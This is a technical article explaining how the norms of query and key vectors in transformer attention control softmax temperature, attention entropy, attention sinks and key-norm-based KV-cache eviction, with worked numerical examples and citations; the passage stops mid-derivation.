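# How query and key norms control the sharpness and entropy of attention

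## Attention scores, softmax temperature and entropy

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a score against every token it may read from, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum. Each score is a dot product of two vectors, so it depends on their lengths, or norms, as well as on the angle between them. The norms help determine whether a token's attention falls on one or two others or spreads over hundreds. They can also grow during training until it becomes unstable, which is why many recent language models restrict them.

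### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, eight in the base model. Each head has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn a token's vector x into a query q, a key k and a value v. The head uses a token's query when that token receives information from others, and its key when others receive information from it. The value is the information they receive. In the base model, a token vector has 512 coordinates, and a query or key has 64.

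When token i reads from token j, the score is the logit

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

where d_k is the head dimension, here 64. The logits of token i against all the tokens it may read from form one row of a matrix. The head applies the softmax function to that row:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The results are the attention weights of token i. The head's output for the token is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so its heads set the logits for those tokens to minus infinity, which makes their softmax weights zero.

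Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of weights j and m in row i is exp(s_ij − s_im), so adding the same number to every logit in the row doesn't change the weights. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the differences and so changes the weights. If two logits differ by 2, one token gets about 7.4 times the weight of the other, and doubling all the logits raises that ratio to about 55.

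A dot product equals the product of the two norms and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the logit is also

s_ij = ||q_i|| ||k_j|| cos θ_ij / √d_k

*Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) and *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) both start from this factorisation. Its three variable factors are the query norm, the key norm and the alignment, which is the cosine. All logits in row i share a query norm and all logits in column j share a key norm, while the alignment is specific to each query-key pair. A sequence of n tokens therefore has n² alignments but 2n norms. Since norms are never negative, the alignment alone determines the sign of a logit.

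### Temperature and entropy

The inverse temperature, β, is the factor that multiplies all the scores entering one softmax. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. At β = 0, every token gets the same weight. As β grows, the weight moves towards the token with the highest score, and in the limit that token gets all of it.

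The inverse temperature β depends on how the score is defined. If all the keys in a row have the same norm, the scores can be the alignments, and β is ||q|| ||k|| / √d_k. If the key norms differ, they must stay in the scores, and β is ||q|| / √d_k.

Attention entropy puts a number on how far the weights spread. For one row it is

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

with the natural logarithm, so that the unit is the nat. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023), which links a fall of this quantity to unstable training, uses the same definition and averages it over the rows. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight (a one-hot row) and ln n when n tokens share it equally. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to picture, since it works as an effective number of tokens attended to. If m tokens share the weight equally and the rest get nothing, exp(H) is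 exactly m.

Suppose a token can attend to four others, whose keys have equal norm and whose alignments with its query are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.25. Its attention depends on β as follows.

| Inverse temperature | Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
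| 16 | 0.982, 0.018, below 0.001, below 0.001 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

The angles are the same in all four rows of the table, and so is the order of the tokens. Only the sharpness changes.

The fall in entropy is not peculiar to these numbers. Write c_j for the scores before β multiplies them and Z for the sum of exp(β c_j). Then H = ln Z − β E[c], where E is the average under the attention weights, and differentiating gives

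dH/dβ = −β Var(c)

with the variance under the same weights. For positive β the entropy must fall as β rises, unless all the scores are equal. The formula also shows why the fall slows down at the end: once one token has nearly all the weight, the variance is close to zero. Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, proved the equivalent statement for temperature, that the average entropy of an attention matrix rises with it. (They work in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

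The maximum entropy of attention grows with the number of available tokens, from 2.3 nats for ten to 6.9 for a thousand, so the same value can mean diffuse attention early in a text and concentrated attention later. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a study of transformers that process images as patches, divides the entropy by its maximum to get a measure between 0 and 1.

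Entropy also does not show which tokens get the weight, and a single token can strongly affect it. In many language models, the first token receives much of the attention whatever its content, a pattern called an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B, an open language model from Meta, and 2.61 when the first token is excluded. If those figures are in nats, they correspond to roughly 3 and 14 effective tokens. Low entropy may therefore reflect one large sink, with attention spread fairly broadly over the other tokens. A token's effect on the output also depends on its value vector as well as its weight. When the same study weighted tokens by their contribution to the output, again excluding the first token, the entropy was 2.27.

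### Why the logit has a factor of 1/√d_k

Dividing by √d_k is a choice of temperature. Vaswani and colleagues justified it by assuming that the coordinates of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product q_i k_i then also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the dot product, a sum of d_k such products, has mean 0 and variance d_k. Its standard deviation is √d_k, which is 8 for a head of dimension 64. Without the division, a gap of one standard deviation between two logits would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. The division reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

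The derivative of a weight a_j with respect to its own logit is a_j(1 − a_j), and with respect to the logit of another weight a_m it is −a_j a_m. When one weight is near 1 and the others are near 0, all of these derivatives are close to zero, so very little gradient passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why earlier work had found unscaled dot products did worse than another scoring method when the head dimension was large.

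The same calculation can be done with norms and angles. A random vector with d_k coordinates of variance 1 has a norm of about √d_k, so the product of the query and key norms is about d_k. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d_k. For a head of dimension 64, the norms are near 8 and the typical cosine has a magnitude of 0.125, so the typical logit has a magnitude of 8 × 8 × 0.125 / 8 = 1. Perfect alignment would raise the logit to 8, and a larger logit would require longer vectors.

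Nahshan and colleagues modelled queries and keys as Gaussian vectors and showed that the attention weights approximately follow a log-normal distribution when the sequence is long and the variances are moderate. Under this approximation, the entropy is ln n − σ²/2, where n is the number of tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the logits. The effective number of tokens, which is the exponential of the entropy, is therefore about 61% of n when σ = 1 and about 14% when σ = 2.

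All this holds for a network at initialisation, and only if the coordinates of its queries and keys start with about unit variance. Training can change W_Q and W_K. If it doubles every entry of W_Q, every query norm in the head doubles, and so does every logit. The factor 1/√d_k is constant, so it does not rescale the logits to a standard deviation of 1.

Measurements confirm that the scale of the logits changes during training. Nahshan and colleagues tracked a small RoBERTa, a text model that learns by filling in hidden words, with one attention head per layer. They defined temperature as one divided by the standard deviation of the logits, and it fell during training. Entropy stayed high in the first layers and fell to about zero in the middle ones. Because this temperature depends on the total spread of the logits, better alignment between queries and keys could lower it, as could longer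 vectors. Govindarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on large vision transformers in which the logits grew until training became unstable, despite the constant scaling factor.

### Normalisation layers and rotary positions

Transformers do contain parts that control the length of vectors. The older one is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, designed to speed up and steady the training of neural networks. It subtracts from a vector the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean and the bias:

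RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared coordinates)

where g is the gain, with one number per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Before the gain acts, the result always has norm √n for a vector of n coordinates. Doubling the input leaves the output of either method unchanged. Zhang and Sennrich found RMSNorm about as good as LayerNorm and 7% to 64% faster, depending on the model, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes it as widely adopted.

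In a standard transformer, the normalisation layers act on the token vector x before the head multiplies it by W_Q and W_K, so they do not fix the norms of the queries and keys. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, so two token vectors of the same length can produce queries of very different lengths, and a larger W_Q makes all queries longer. Normalising the queries and keys is a separate step called QK-norm. Tao and colleagues note that OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, two recent families of language models, use it.

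The dot product of a query and a key contains no information about the two tokens' positions unless the model adds it. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's embedding at the bottom of the network, which can change both the direction and the length of the queries and keys computed from it. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different fixed speed for each pair. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on the two positions only through their difference.

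Rotating a vector does not change its length, as Su and colleagues point out. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) lists this preservation of the norm among the properties that keep the method numerically stable. The factorisation of the logit therefore still holds under RoPE, as long as θ is the angle after the rotation. The rotation adds the effect of distance only through this angle.

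For each pair of tokens, the angle between the query and the key thus already reflects how well the tokens' content matches and how far apart they are in the sequence. What do the query and key norms add?

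## How the length of a query sets how sharply its token attends

The norm of a token's query is a common factor of every logit in its row:

s_ij = β_i c_ij, where β_i = ||q_i|| / √d_k and c_ij = ||k_j|| cos θ_ij

The scores c_ij depend on the keys and on the direction of the query, but not on its length. The factor β_i is the row's inverse temperature and is specific to token i, so two tokens can attend to the same keys in the same head, one sharply and the other diffusely. Govindarajan and colleagues designed QUEST, their variant of attention, to keep this per-token control while fixing the length of the keys.

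If the keys and the query's direction stay the same, lengthening the query multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, which widens the gaps between them but preserves their order. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention* that if one key has p times the weight of another, multiplying the query by a changes the ratio to p^a. If the ratio is two, for example, doubling the query's length raises it to four, and halving the length lowers it to about 1.4.

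The head has no separate output for this temperature. Because normalisation comes before W_Q in a standard transformer, a token's query norm depends mainly on the direction of its vector x. To lengthen a query without turning it, earlier layers would have to shift x towards directions that W_Q maps onto the query's current direction. *Selective Attention* (2024) proposes multiplying each query directly by a learned function of the token's embedding and position. This needs three vectors per head and increases the parameter count by less than 0.1%.

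### How fast the entropy falls

The entropy formula dH/dβ = −β Var(c) rests on how each attention weight responds to β. Drop the row index i, and let E and Var again be the mean and variance under the weights. Then

da_j/dβ = a_j (c_j − E[c])

Multiplying the derivative of each attention weight by c_j and summing over the keys shows that the mean score E[c] rises with β at the rate Var(c). The entropy is H = ln Z − β E[c], where Z is the softmax denominator. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is E[c], which cancels the −E[c] from the product rule, so dH/dβ = −β Var(c).

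*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) derives the result from the derivatives of ln Z. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves it in terms of the temperature T = 1/β, where the derivative of the entropy with respect to T is Var(c)/T³.

Differentiating a key's weight with respect to query length shows that, as the query lengthens, the key gains weight if its score is above the current average and loses weight if its score is below. The average also rises, so keys that gained weight at first begin to lose it, until only the top key is still gaining.

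The result is simplest in terms of the logits s_j = β c_j. Because β is proportional to the query norm,

dH/d(ln ||q||) = −Var(s)

Lengthening a query by 1% lowers its token's entropy by about 0.01 times the variance of the logits in its row. If all the logits are equal, the variance is zero and attention stays uniform at any query length. The first token of a text in a language model can attend only to itself, so the length of its query has no effect.

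When the query norm is zero, the entropy is ln n. As the norm goes to infinity, the entropy falls to zero, or to ln m if m keys tie for the top score.

Entropy falls slowly when β is small, because the factor β is itself small, and when β is large, because the variance vanishes. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) uses the point where entropy falls fastest to mark the boundary between diffuse and concentrated attention. For random patterns of unit length in d dimensions, it places that boundary at β of order √d, where the logits have a standard deviation of about 1.

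For short queries, the entropy is approximately ln n − σ²/2, where σ² is the unweighted variance of the row's logits, even if queries and keys are not Gaussian. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *Efficient Linear Attention for Multivariate Time Series Modeling via Entropy Calibration* by expanding the entropy around uniform attention. Since σ² grows with the square of the query norm, doubling the norm of a short query roughly quadruples the gap between its entropy and the maximum. Zhang and colleagues found many nearly uniform rows in a transformer that forecasts road traffic, so this regime does occur in practice.

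### An example with four keys

For example, a head of dimension 64 might have four keys of norm 8 whose cosines with the query are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Dividing by √64 cancels the key norm, so each logit is the query norm times the cosine.

| Query norm | Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Entropy lost per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.371, 0.275, 0.204, 0.151 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
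| 3 | 0.610, 0.248, 0.101, 0.041 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002, below 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.998, 0.002, below 0.001, below 0.001 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

At a norm of 1, the first key has 1.35 times the weight of the second, and the token averages over all four values almost evenly. At a norm of 10, the ratio is 1.35 to the tenth power, or about 20, and the output is close to a copy of the first key's value. Entropy falls fastest at a norm of about 3. The second key's weight shows the reversal described above. It rises from 0.250 to about 0.277 at a norm of 1.4, where the average cosine reaches 0.6, and then falls.

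The approximation for short queries works well at a norm of 1. The four logits have a variance of 0.1125, so the approximation gives an entropy of 1.330 nats, compared with the exact value of 1.332.

Suppose another token has a query of norm 10 whose cosines with the four keys are 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0. Its logits, and so its attention weights, match those of the norm-1 query in the table. A long query gives sharp attention only if the keys differ along its direction. When only a query's length changes, its norm fully determines the change in entropy, but queries with the same norm can give very different entropies if they point in different directions.

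### Linear attention loses this control

Softmax attention compares every query with every key, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponential of the dot product with a product of transformed vectors, φ(q) · φ(k), where the feature map φ usually makes all coordinates non-negative. The weight of key j becomes

a_j = φ(q) · φ(k_j) / Σ_m φ(q) · φ(k_m)

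The model can add up the transformed keys once and reuse the sum for every query, which makes the amount of computation proportional to the number of tokens. But φ(q) is a factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so its length cancels. Fan and colleagues call this magnitude neglect.

A common feature map is ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero. Multiplying a query by 10 multiplies its ReLU features by 10 but does not change the weights. If the vectors in the four-key example have no negative coordinates, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the weights are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0 at every query norm above zero.

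Other feature maps do not cancel the query norm exactly, because the length of φ(q) cancels rather than the length of q. The map 1 + ELU, for instance, turns a positive coordinate x into x + 1 and a negative one into e^x, so lengthening the query changes the direction of φ(q) and shifts the weights somewhat. For very long queries, the added 1 becomes negligible and the weights approach those that ReLU features of the query would give, whereas under softmax they would concentrate on a single key.

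*Norm×Direction* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives one theorem for each kind of attention. According to the softmax theorem, multiplying a query by any factor above some constant c₀ lowers the entropy. The derivative above gives a stronger result, that any factor above 1 is enough unless all the scores are equal.

Their theorem for linear attention supposes that multiplying the query by c multiplies each coordinate of φ(q) by something between c₁ and c₂. The entropy can then change by at most

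ln(c₂/c₁) + (c₂/c₁ − 1) H

For ReLU, c₁ and c₂ are equal and the bound is zero, so the entropy is independent of the query norm. For other maps, the theorem only limits how much the entropy can change with the norm. With the exponential feature map of Nahshan and colleagues, the ratio c₂/c₁ grows exponentially with the spread of the query's coordinates, so the bound allows large changes. Meng and colleagues conclude that entropy in existing linear attention has no negative correlation with the query norm, but the theorem alone does not establish this for maps other than ReLU.

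To restore the norm, they make it control an exponent. Their feature map divides the query by its length and raises the size of each coordinate to the power

f(||q||) = λ (b + tanh ||q||)

where λ and b are constants. A higher power widens the gap between large and small coordinates. With λ = 3 and b = 0.5, the best setting in their tests, the exponent rises from 1.5 for very short queries to almost 4.5 for long ones. If one coordinate is twice as large as another, its transformed value is 2.8 times as large at the low end and about 23 times at the high end. The tanh function is already at 0.995 when its input is 3, so this map hardly distinguishes between queries longer than that. Under softmax, the norm has no such ceiling.

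The method also changes how coordinates with opposite signs combine. ReLU discards every negative coordinate. Meng and colleagues instead turn each coordinate into two numbers, its size times the cosine of a bounded angle and its size times the sine of the same angle. A coordinate's contribution to the query-key product is then its size in the query times its size in the key times the cosine of the difference between the two angles. The contribution is never negative, and it is smaller when the signs differ.

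They tested the parts separately in a Swin-T image classifier with about 29 million parameters. Accuracy on ImageNet was 82.1% with ReLU and a fixed exponent, 82.5% with the cosine construction added, and 82.9% once the exponent also depended on the query norm. This last change added 0.4 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from a different average exponent, because the comparison does not separate that effect from the dependence on each query's norm. Their headline gain of up to 7.5 points comes from comparing whole architectures.

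The gains in language models were of similar size. Meng and colleagues put the norm-dependent map into DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two linear-attention designs, and trained models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Average accuracy on common-sense tasks rose from 43.6% to 44.3% for DeltaNet and from 44.3% to 44.8% for Gated DeltaNet. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell on WikiText from 29.1 to 27.8 for DeltaNet and from 26.6 to 25.9 for Gated DeltaNet. On LAMBADA, another text dataset, it fell for DeltaNet but rose slightly for Gated DeltaNet.

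Other repairs restore the norm in different places. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) applies a softmax across heads, so a long query selects one head and suppresses the others. Zhang and colleagues give each query a temperature based on the spread of its logits, which produced smaller forecasting errors than a shared temperature on one traffic dataset. Their rule preserves only part of the query norm's effect, because rows with a moderate spread end up about equally sharp, while rows with a large spread can still become sharper.

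Fan and colleagues also tested the reverse, removing the query norm from softmax attention by dividing every query by its length. In DeiT-T, a small image classifier, this lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.0%, close to the 69.8% of a version with linear attention, and made the attention maps much smoother.

This change removed the differences in query length between tokens, but it probably also made all the queries much shorter, since a vector with 64 coordinates of unit variance has a norm of about 8. Govindarajan and colleagues also set every query to unit length in the same kind of model, but they dropped the division by √d_k, which makes the logits eight times larger for the same vectors. They measured 72.7%, against 72.6% for standard attention. Much of the loss that Fan and colleagues saw may therefore have come from a temperature that was too high for every token, rather than from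 the missing differences in query length.

### Query norms in trained models

There is little data on query norms in trained models. Meng and colleagues plotted query norm against attention entropy in a Swin Transformer processing ImageNet images and found a strong negative correlation. Key norms had no consistent relation to entropy. The plots cover only one vision model, and the correlation need not hold in every head, because entropy also depends on how much the keys differ along each query's direction.

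Averages over whole heads are harder to interpret. *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for visualising queries and keys, showed large differences between the two norms in many early heads of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Heads with short queries tended to have long keys, and vice versa. Across GPT-2's heads, the mean query norm was 4.59 lower than the mean key norm, while in BERT, a text model from Google, it was 0.41 higher. The experts consulted for the study could not explain the gap.

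A difference in query norm between heads or layers has no effect on attention by itself. Doubling all of a head's queries and halving all its keys leaves every logit unchanged. A head with short queries can therefore attend as sharply as one with long queries if its keys are long enough. Query norms can be compared between tokens within a head, but between heads or layers only their product with the key norms is meaningful.

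*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) estimates an effective inverse temperature for each layer by averaging the largest logit from each head. In both the small and the large GPT-2, this value starts high in the first layer, drops, rises sharply and falls again. The pattern shows that sharpness varies with depth, but the variation need not come from query length, because the largest logit depends on the query norm, the key norm and the angle between the two vectors.

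Larger surveys have focused on keys. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) measured key norms in 5,888 heads from 16 language models, and *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) did so in nine models. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) measured the norms of the token vectors that reach the heads, weighted by the attention they receive. In a model that normalises these vectors first, 90% had norms within 20% of the median. Query norms can still vary more widely, because W_Q can stretch two vectors of equal length by very different amounts.

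Tao and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions depend on its query norms. They used a model with about 190 million parameters and standard attention, and ran it on 128 passages of 512 tokens. Just before the attention step in every layer, they gave each query the norm of the query at the same position in another passage and left its direction unchanged. Swapping the norms separately in each head raised the prediction loss by 0.176 nats, a 19% increase in perplexity. The loss rose by only 0.017 nats when they joined a token's queries from all 12 heads into one vector and swapped only its total length.

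The difference between these results suggests that the useful information lies mainly in which heads have long queries for a given token, and less in whether the token's queries are long overall. The exchange preserves any differences in norm that depend only on position, so it may understate how much the model relies on query length. Exchanging key norms raised the loss far more, by 0.188 for the total length and by 0.769 when done head by head.

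## How the length of a key changes the attention a token receives

The norm of a token's key is a common factor of every logit in its column:

s_ij = ||k_j|| × (||q_i|| cos θ_ij / √d_k)

Tao and colleagues note that changing a key's length changes its token's logit with every query that can attend to it. The other logits in each row stay the same, so lengthening a key, unlike lengthening a query, can change how the tokens rank by attention.

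Suppose a query has norm 2 and there are two keys. Key A has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and key B has norm 3 and a cosine of 0.4. Without the factor 1/√d_k, the scores are 1.8 for A and 2.4 for B, so B gets more weight even though A is much closer to the query in direction. Changing the query's length multiplies both scores by the same factor and so can't put A ahead, but shortening B to a norm below 2.25 does.

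The next table varies only the length of B and treats the scores as logits.

| Norm of key B | Score of key B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.142 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| 2.25 | 1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.19 |

### Longer keys do not always attract more attention

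Lengthening a key increases the attention its token receives only if the key has a positive cosine with the query. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026), in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, write that a key with a large norm gets more attention from any query that is not perpendicular to it, but when the cosine is negative, a larger norm lowers the score. If key B had a cosine of −0.2 with the query, its score would be −0.4 at norm 1 and −1.2 at norm 3. Tripling its length would cut its weight relative to any other token by 55%.

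The derivative of the attention weight gives the general rule:

da_ij/d(ln ||k_j||) = a_ij (1 − a_ij) s_ij

Lengthening a key raises its attention weight for queries where its logit is positive and lowers it where the logit is negative. A key often aligns positively with some queries and negatively with others. Lengthening it makes the first group attend to the token more and the second group less, which widens the gap between the groups but doesn't necessarily increase the number of queries that attend to the token.

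A token still receives attention when its key shrinks to zero length. Its logit becomes 0, which is higher than every negative logit in the row. If most logits are negative, a token with a very short key receives more attention than most others.

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* nevertheless calls the dot product blind to key norm, in a narrower sense. If attention scored tokens by the squared distance between query and key, the logits would contain

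−||q − k||²/2 = q · k − ||q||²/2 − ||k||²/2

When attention scores are based on the negative squared distance between query and key, the query-norm term is the same for the whole row, so the softmax cancels it. The key-norm term remains and penalises long keys. Dot-product scores lack this penalty, but the key norm still affects attention through q · k. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* shows that the two kinds of score give the same weights if all keys have the same norm, but finds that key norms differ in trained models.

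### One key's length can raise or lower the entropy

In the table, entropy rises while B catches up with A and falls once B has overtaken it. For one row, the derivative is

dH/d(ln ||k_j||) = −a_j s_j (s_j − E[s])

where E[s] is the mean logit under the attention weights. If a key's logit is positive but below this mean, lengthening the key raises the entropy, because it brings a weaker competitor closer to the leaders. If the logit is positive and above the mean, lengthening the key lowers the entropy. Both effects reverse for a negative logit.

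The derivatives for all the keys sum to −Var(s), the same result as for the query norm. Lengthening every key in a head by the same factor multiplies all the logits by that factor, so the factor acts as an inverse temperature for every query. Lengthening only one key has no such uniform effect, which fits Meng and colleagues' observation that key norms had no consistent relation to entropy in their image model.

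### How much key norms vary

Dehghankar and Asudeh measured key norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. They gave it a short technical prompt, let it generate 128 tokens and recorded every key after the RoPE rotation. This produced 21,616 keys, from 28 layers with four sets of keys each and 193 positions. Their norms ranged from 0.37 to 923, with a mean of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 100.1.

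Most of this variation is probably between layers, where the mean norm differed by a factor of 17, compared with 2.5 between heads and 1.4 between positions. Keys with norms of 923 and 0.37 may therefore never appear in the same softmax.

The longest key in a typical head is not much longer than the rest. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* divides the largest squared key norm in each head by the average squared norm. This ratio averaged 1.5 over 5,888 heads, and 1.48 over the subset from three Qwen models. The longest key in a typical head is therefore only about 1.2 times as long as the root-mean-square key. The most extreme head, in OPT-350m, had a ratio of 26, which makes its longest key about five times the root-mean-square length. Unusually short keys have little effect on the ratio, since shrinking one key out of hundreds to zero barely changes the average.

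*All Routes Lead to Collapse* measured key norms in four GPT-2 and five Pythia models on 150 passages of 128 tokens. The standard deviation of the norms was between 15% and 31% of their mean, averaged over layers. Differences of this size matter when logits are large. If a key's logit is 4, making the key 25% longer raises the logit to 5 and multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by 2.7.

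A large key norm can also have little effect on attention. If a head adds the same vector b to all its keys, their norms may grow greatly, but every logit in row i shifts by the same amount, q_i · b / √d_k. The softmax cancels this shift, so the attention weights don't change.

Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias vector to its keys. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a study of storing models at lower numerical precision, found entries as large as 402 in the key biases of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), the bias accounts for at least 99.7% of the squared length of the average key in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The bias does not cancel exactly in the softmax, because the model adds it before RoPE, which rotates it by a different angle at each position. Its remaining effect depends on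 the query and the distance between the tokens, but not on the content of the token being read. Much of the length of Qwen's longest keys may therefore be unrelated to the content of their tokens.

### Attention sinks have short keys

Attention sinks are the main counterexample to the idea that long keys attract attention. The sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, cites a finding that this token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

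In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) split the attention logits of Llama 3 8B into the query and key norms and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. From an early layer on, the first token's key was much shorter than the average key, so the product of the norms was small. The first token still had by far the highest logit because its cosine was so large.

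Later papers report the same pattern. In *SinkRouter*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that the first token's key is shorter than those of ordinary tokens across layers in Llama 3.1 8B, another text model and two models that also process images. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes short sink keys with high cosines in models that handle several kinds of input. *KeyDiff* (2025) also attributes the attention that short sink keys receive to their alignment with the queries.

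A token with a short key can still receive most of the attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a head of dimension 64 has a query of norm 20, 100 ordinary keys of norm 10 that each have a cosine of −0.1 with the query, and one sink key of norm 4 with a cosine of 0.4. The ordinary logits are −2.5 and the sink's logit is 4, so the sink gets 665 times the weight of any other token and 87% of the total. Its short key limits its weight, since a longer key with the same cosine would give it even more. With a key of length zero, the sink would still get 12 times the weight of each ordinary token.

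The gap in this example is realistic. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* found that in one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's logit was on average 6.1 above the mean of its row. A token's logit with itself was only 1.5 above the mean.

Why do so many queries align with this one key? Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the process through Llama and Qwen models:

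1. One or two early layers write enormous values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector.
2. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length before the next attention step. The few large coordinates survive, and all the others shrink to almost nothing.
3. The proportions between the large coordinates hardly vary, so the normalised vector is nearly the same whatever the first token is.
4. W_K turns this vector into a nearly constant key that varies along only one or two dimensions. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys.

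These steps also explain how a token with a huge vector can have a tiny key. Normalisation removes the vector's size, so the key's length depends on how strongly W_K stretches the few coordinates that are left.

Gu and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this account. They counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of the attention on average in texts of 64 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so for ordinary text and 91% for random tokens, but none did when the text was one token repeated 64 times. In the repeated text, every position has the same vector, including the same very large coordinates, so the first key no longer differs from the others in the way that made it a sink.

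Sun and colleagues also trained models of about 7 billion parameters with different head dimensions. The share of sink heads rose from 4.1% at dimension 8 to 46.0% at dimension 128. They argue that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the others. But smaller heads also have less capacity in general, and models with them predicted text worse, so this result is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation than the repeated-token test.

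The first token's value vector is also short, so a head that gives it most of the attention adds little to the query token's representation. Softmax weights must sum to one, and a sink absorbs the weight not needed for other tokens. The sink's key must align with most queries, but it need not be long.

### Short keys and the choice of what to keep in memory

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and one way to limit its size is eviction, which deletes the entries least likely to matter for later tokens. Attention weights are hard to use for choosing which entries to delete, because future weights depend on queries that do not exist yet, and fast implementations of attention do not store the weights they compute.

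Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, found that tokens with short keys tended to receive more attention in Llama 2 7B. They therefore used the key norm to choose which cache entries to delete, starting with the longest keys. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma predicted Wikipedia text no worse with up to half the cache removed. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B still found a sentence hidden in a long text with 99% accuracy after half its cache was removed, and a hidden passkey with 100% accuracy after 90% was removed.

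Keeping only the longest keys reduced accuracy on both retrieval tasks to about zero, well below the accuracy after deleting entries at random. The loss of the sinks, which have short keys and which the model relies on in most heads, may partly explain this failure. But sinks cannot fully explain why keeping the shortest keys works, because finding a passkey also requires the entries that carry information about it.

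Devoto and colleagues did not have a firm explanation. They noticed that short keys had a few very large coordinates, and that setting these to zero changed the attention maps, while zeroing random coordinates did not. In the study of omni-modal models, zeroing the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys likewise reduced attention to the sinks. These tests show which coordinates produce the high logits, but they don't separate the effect of a key's direction from that of its length, because zeroing its largest coordinate changes both.

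Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, explained the correlation by the sign of the alignment. For a fixed key, the average dot product over many queries equals the dot product with the average query q̄:

average of q · k = ||q̄|| ||k|| cos(q̄, k)

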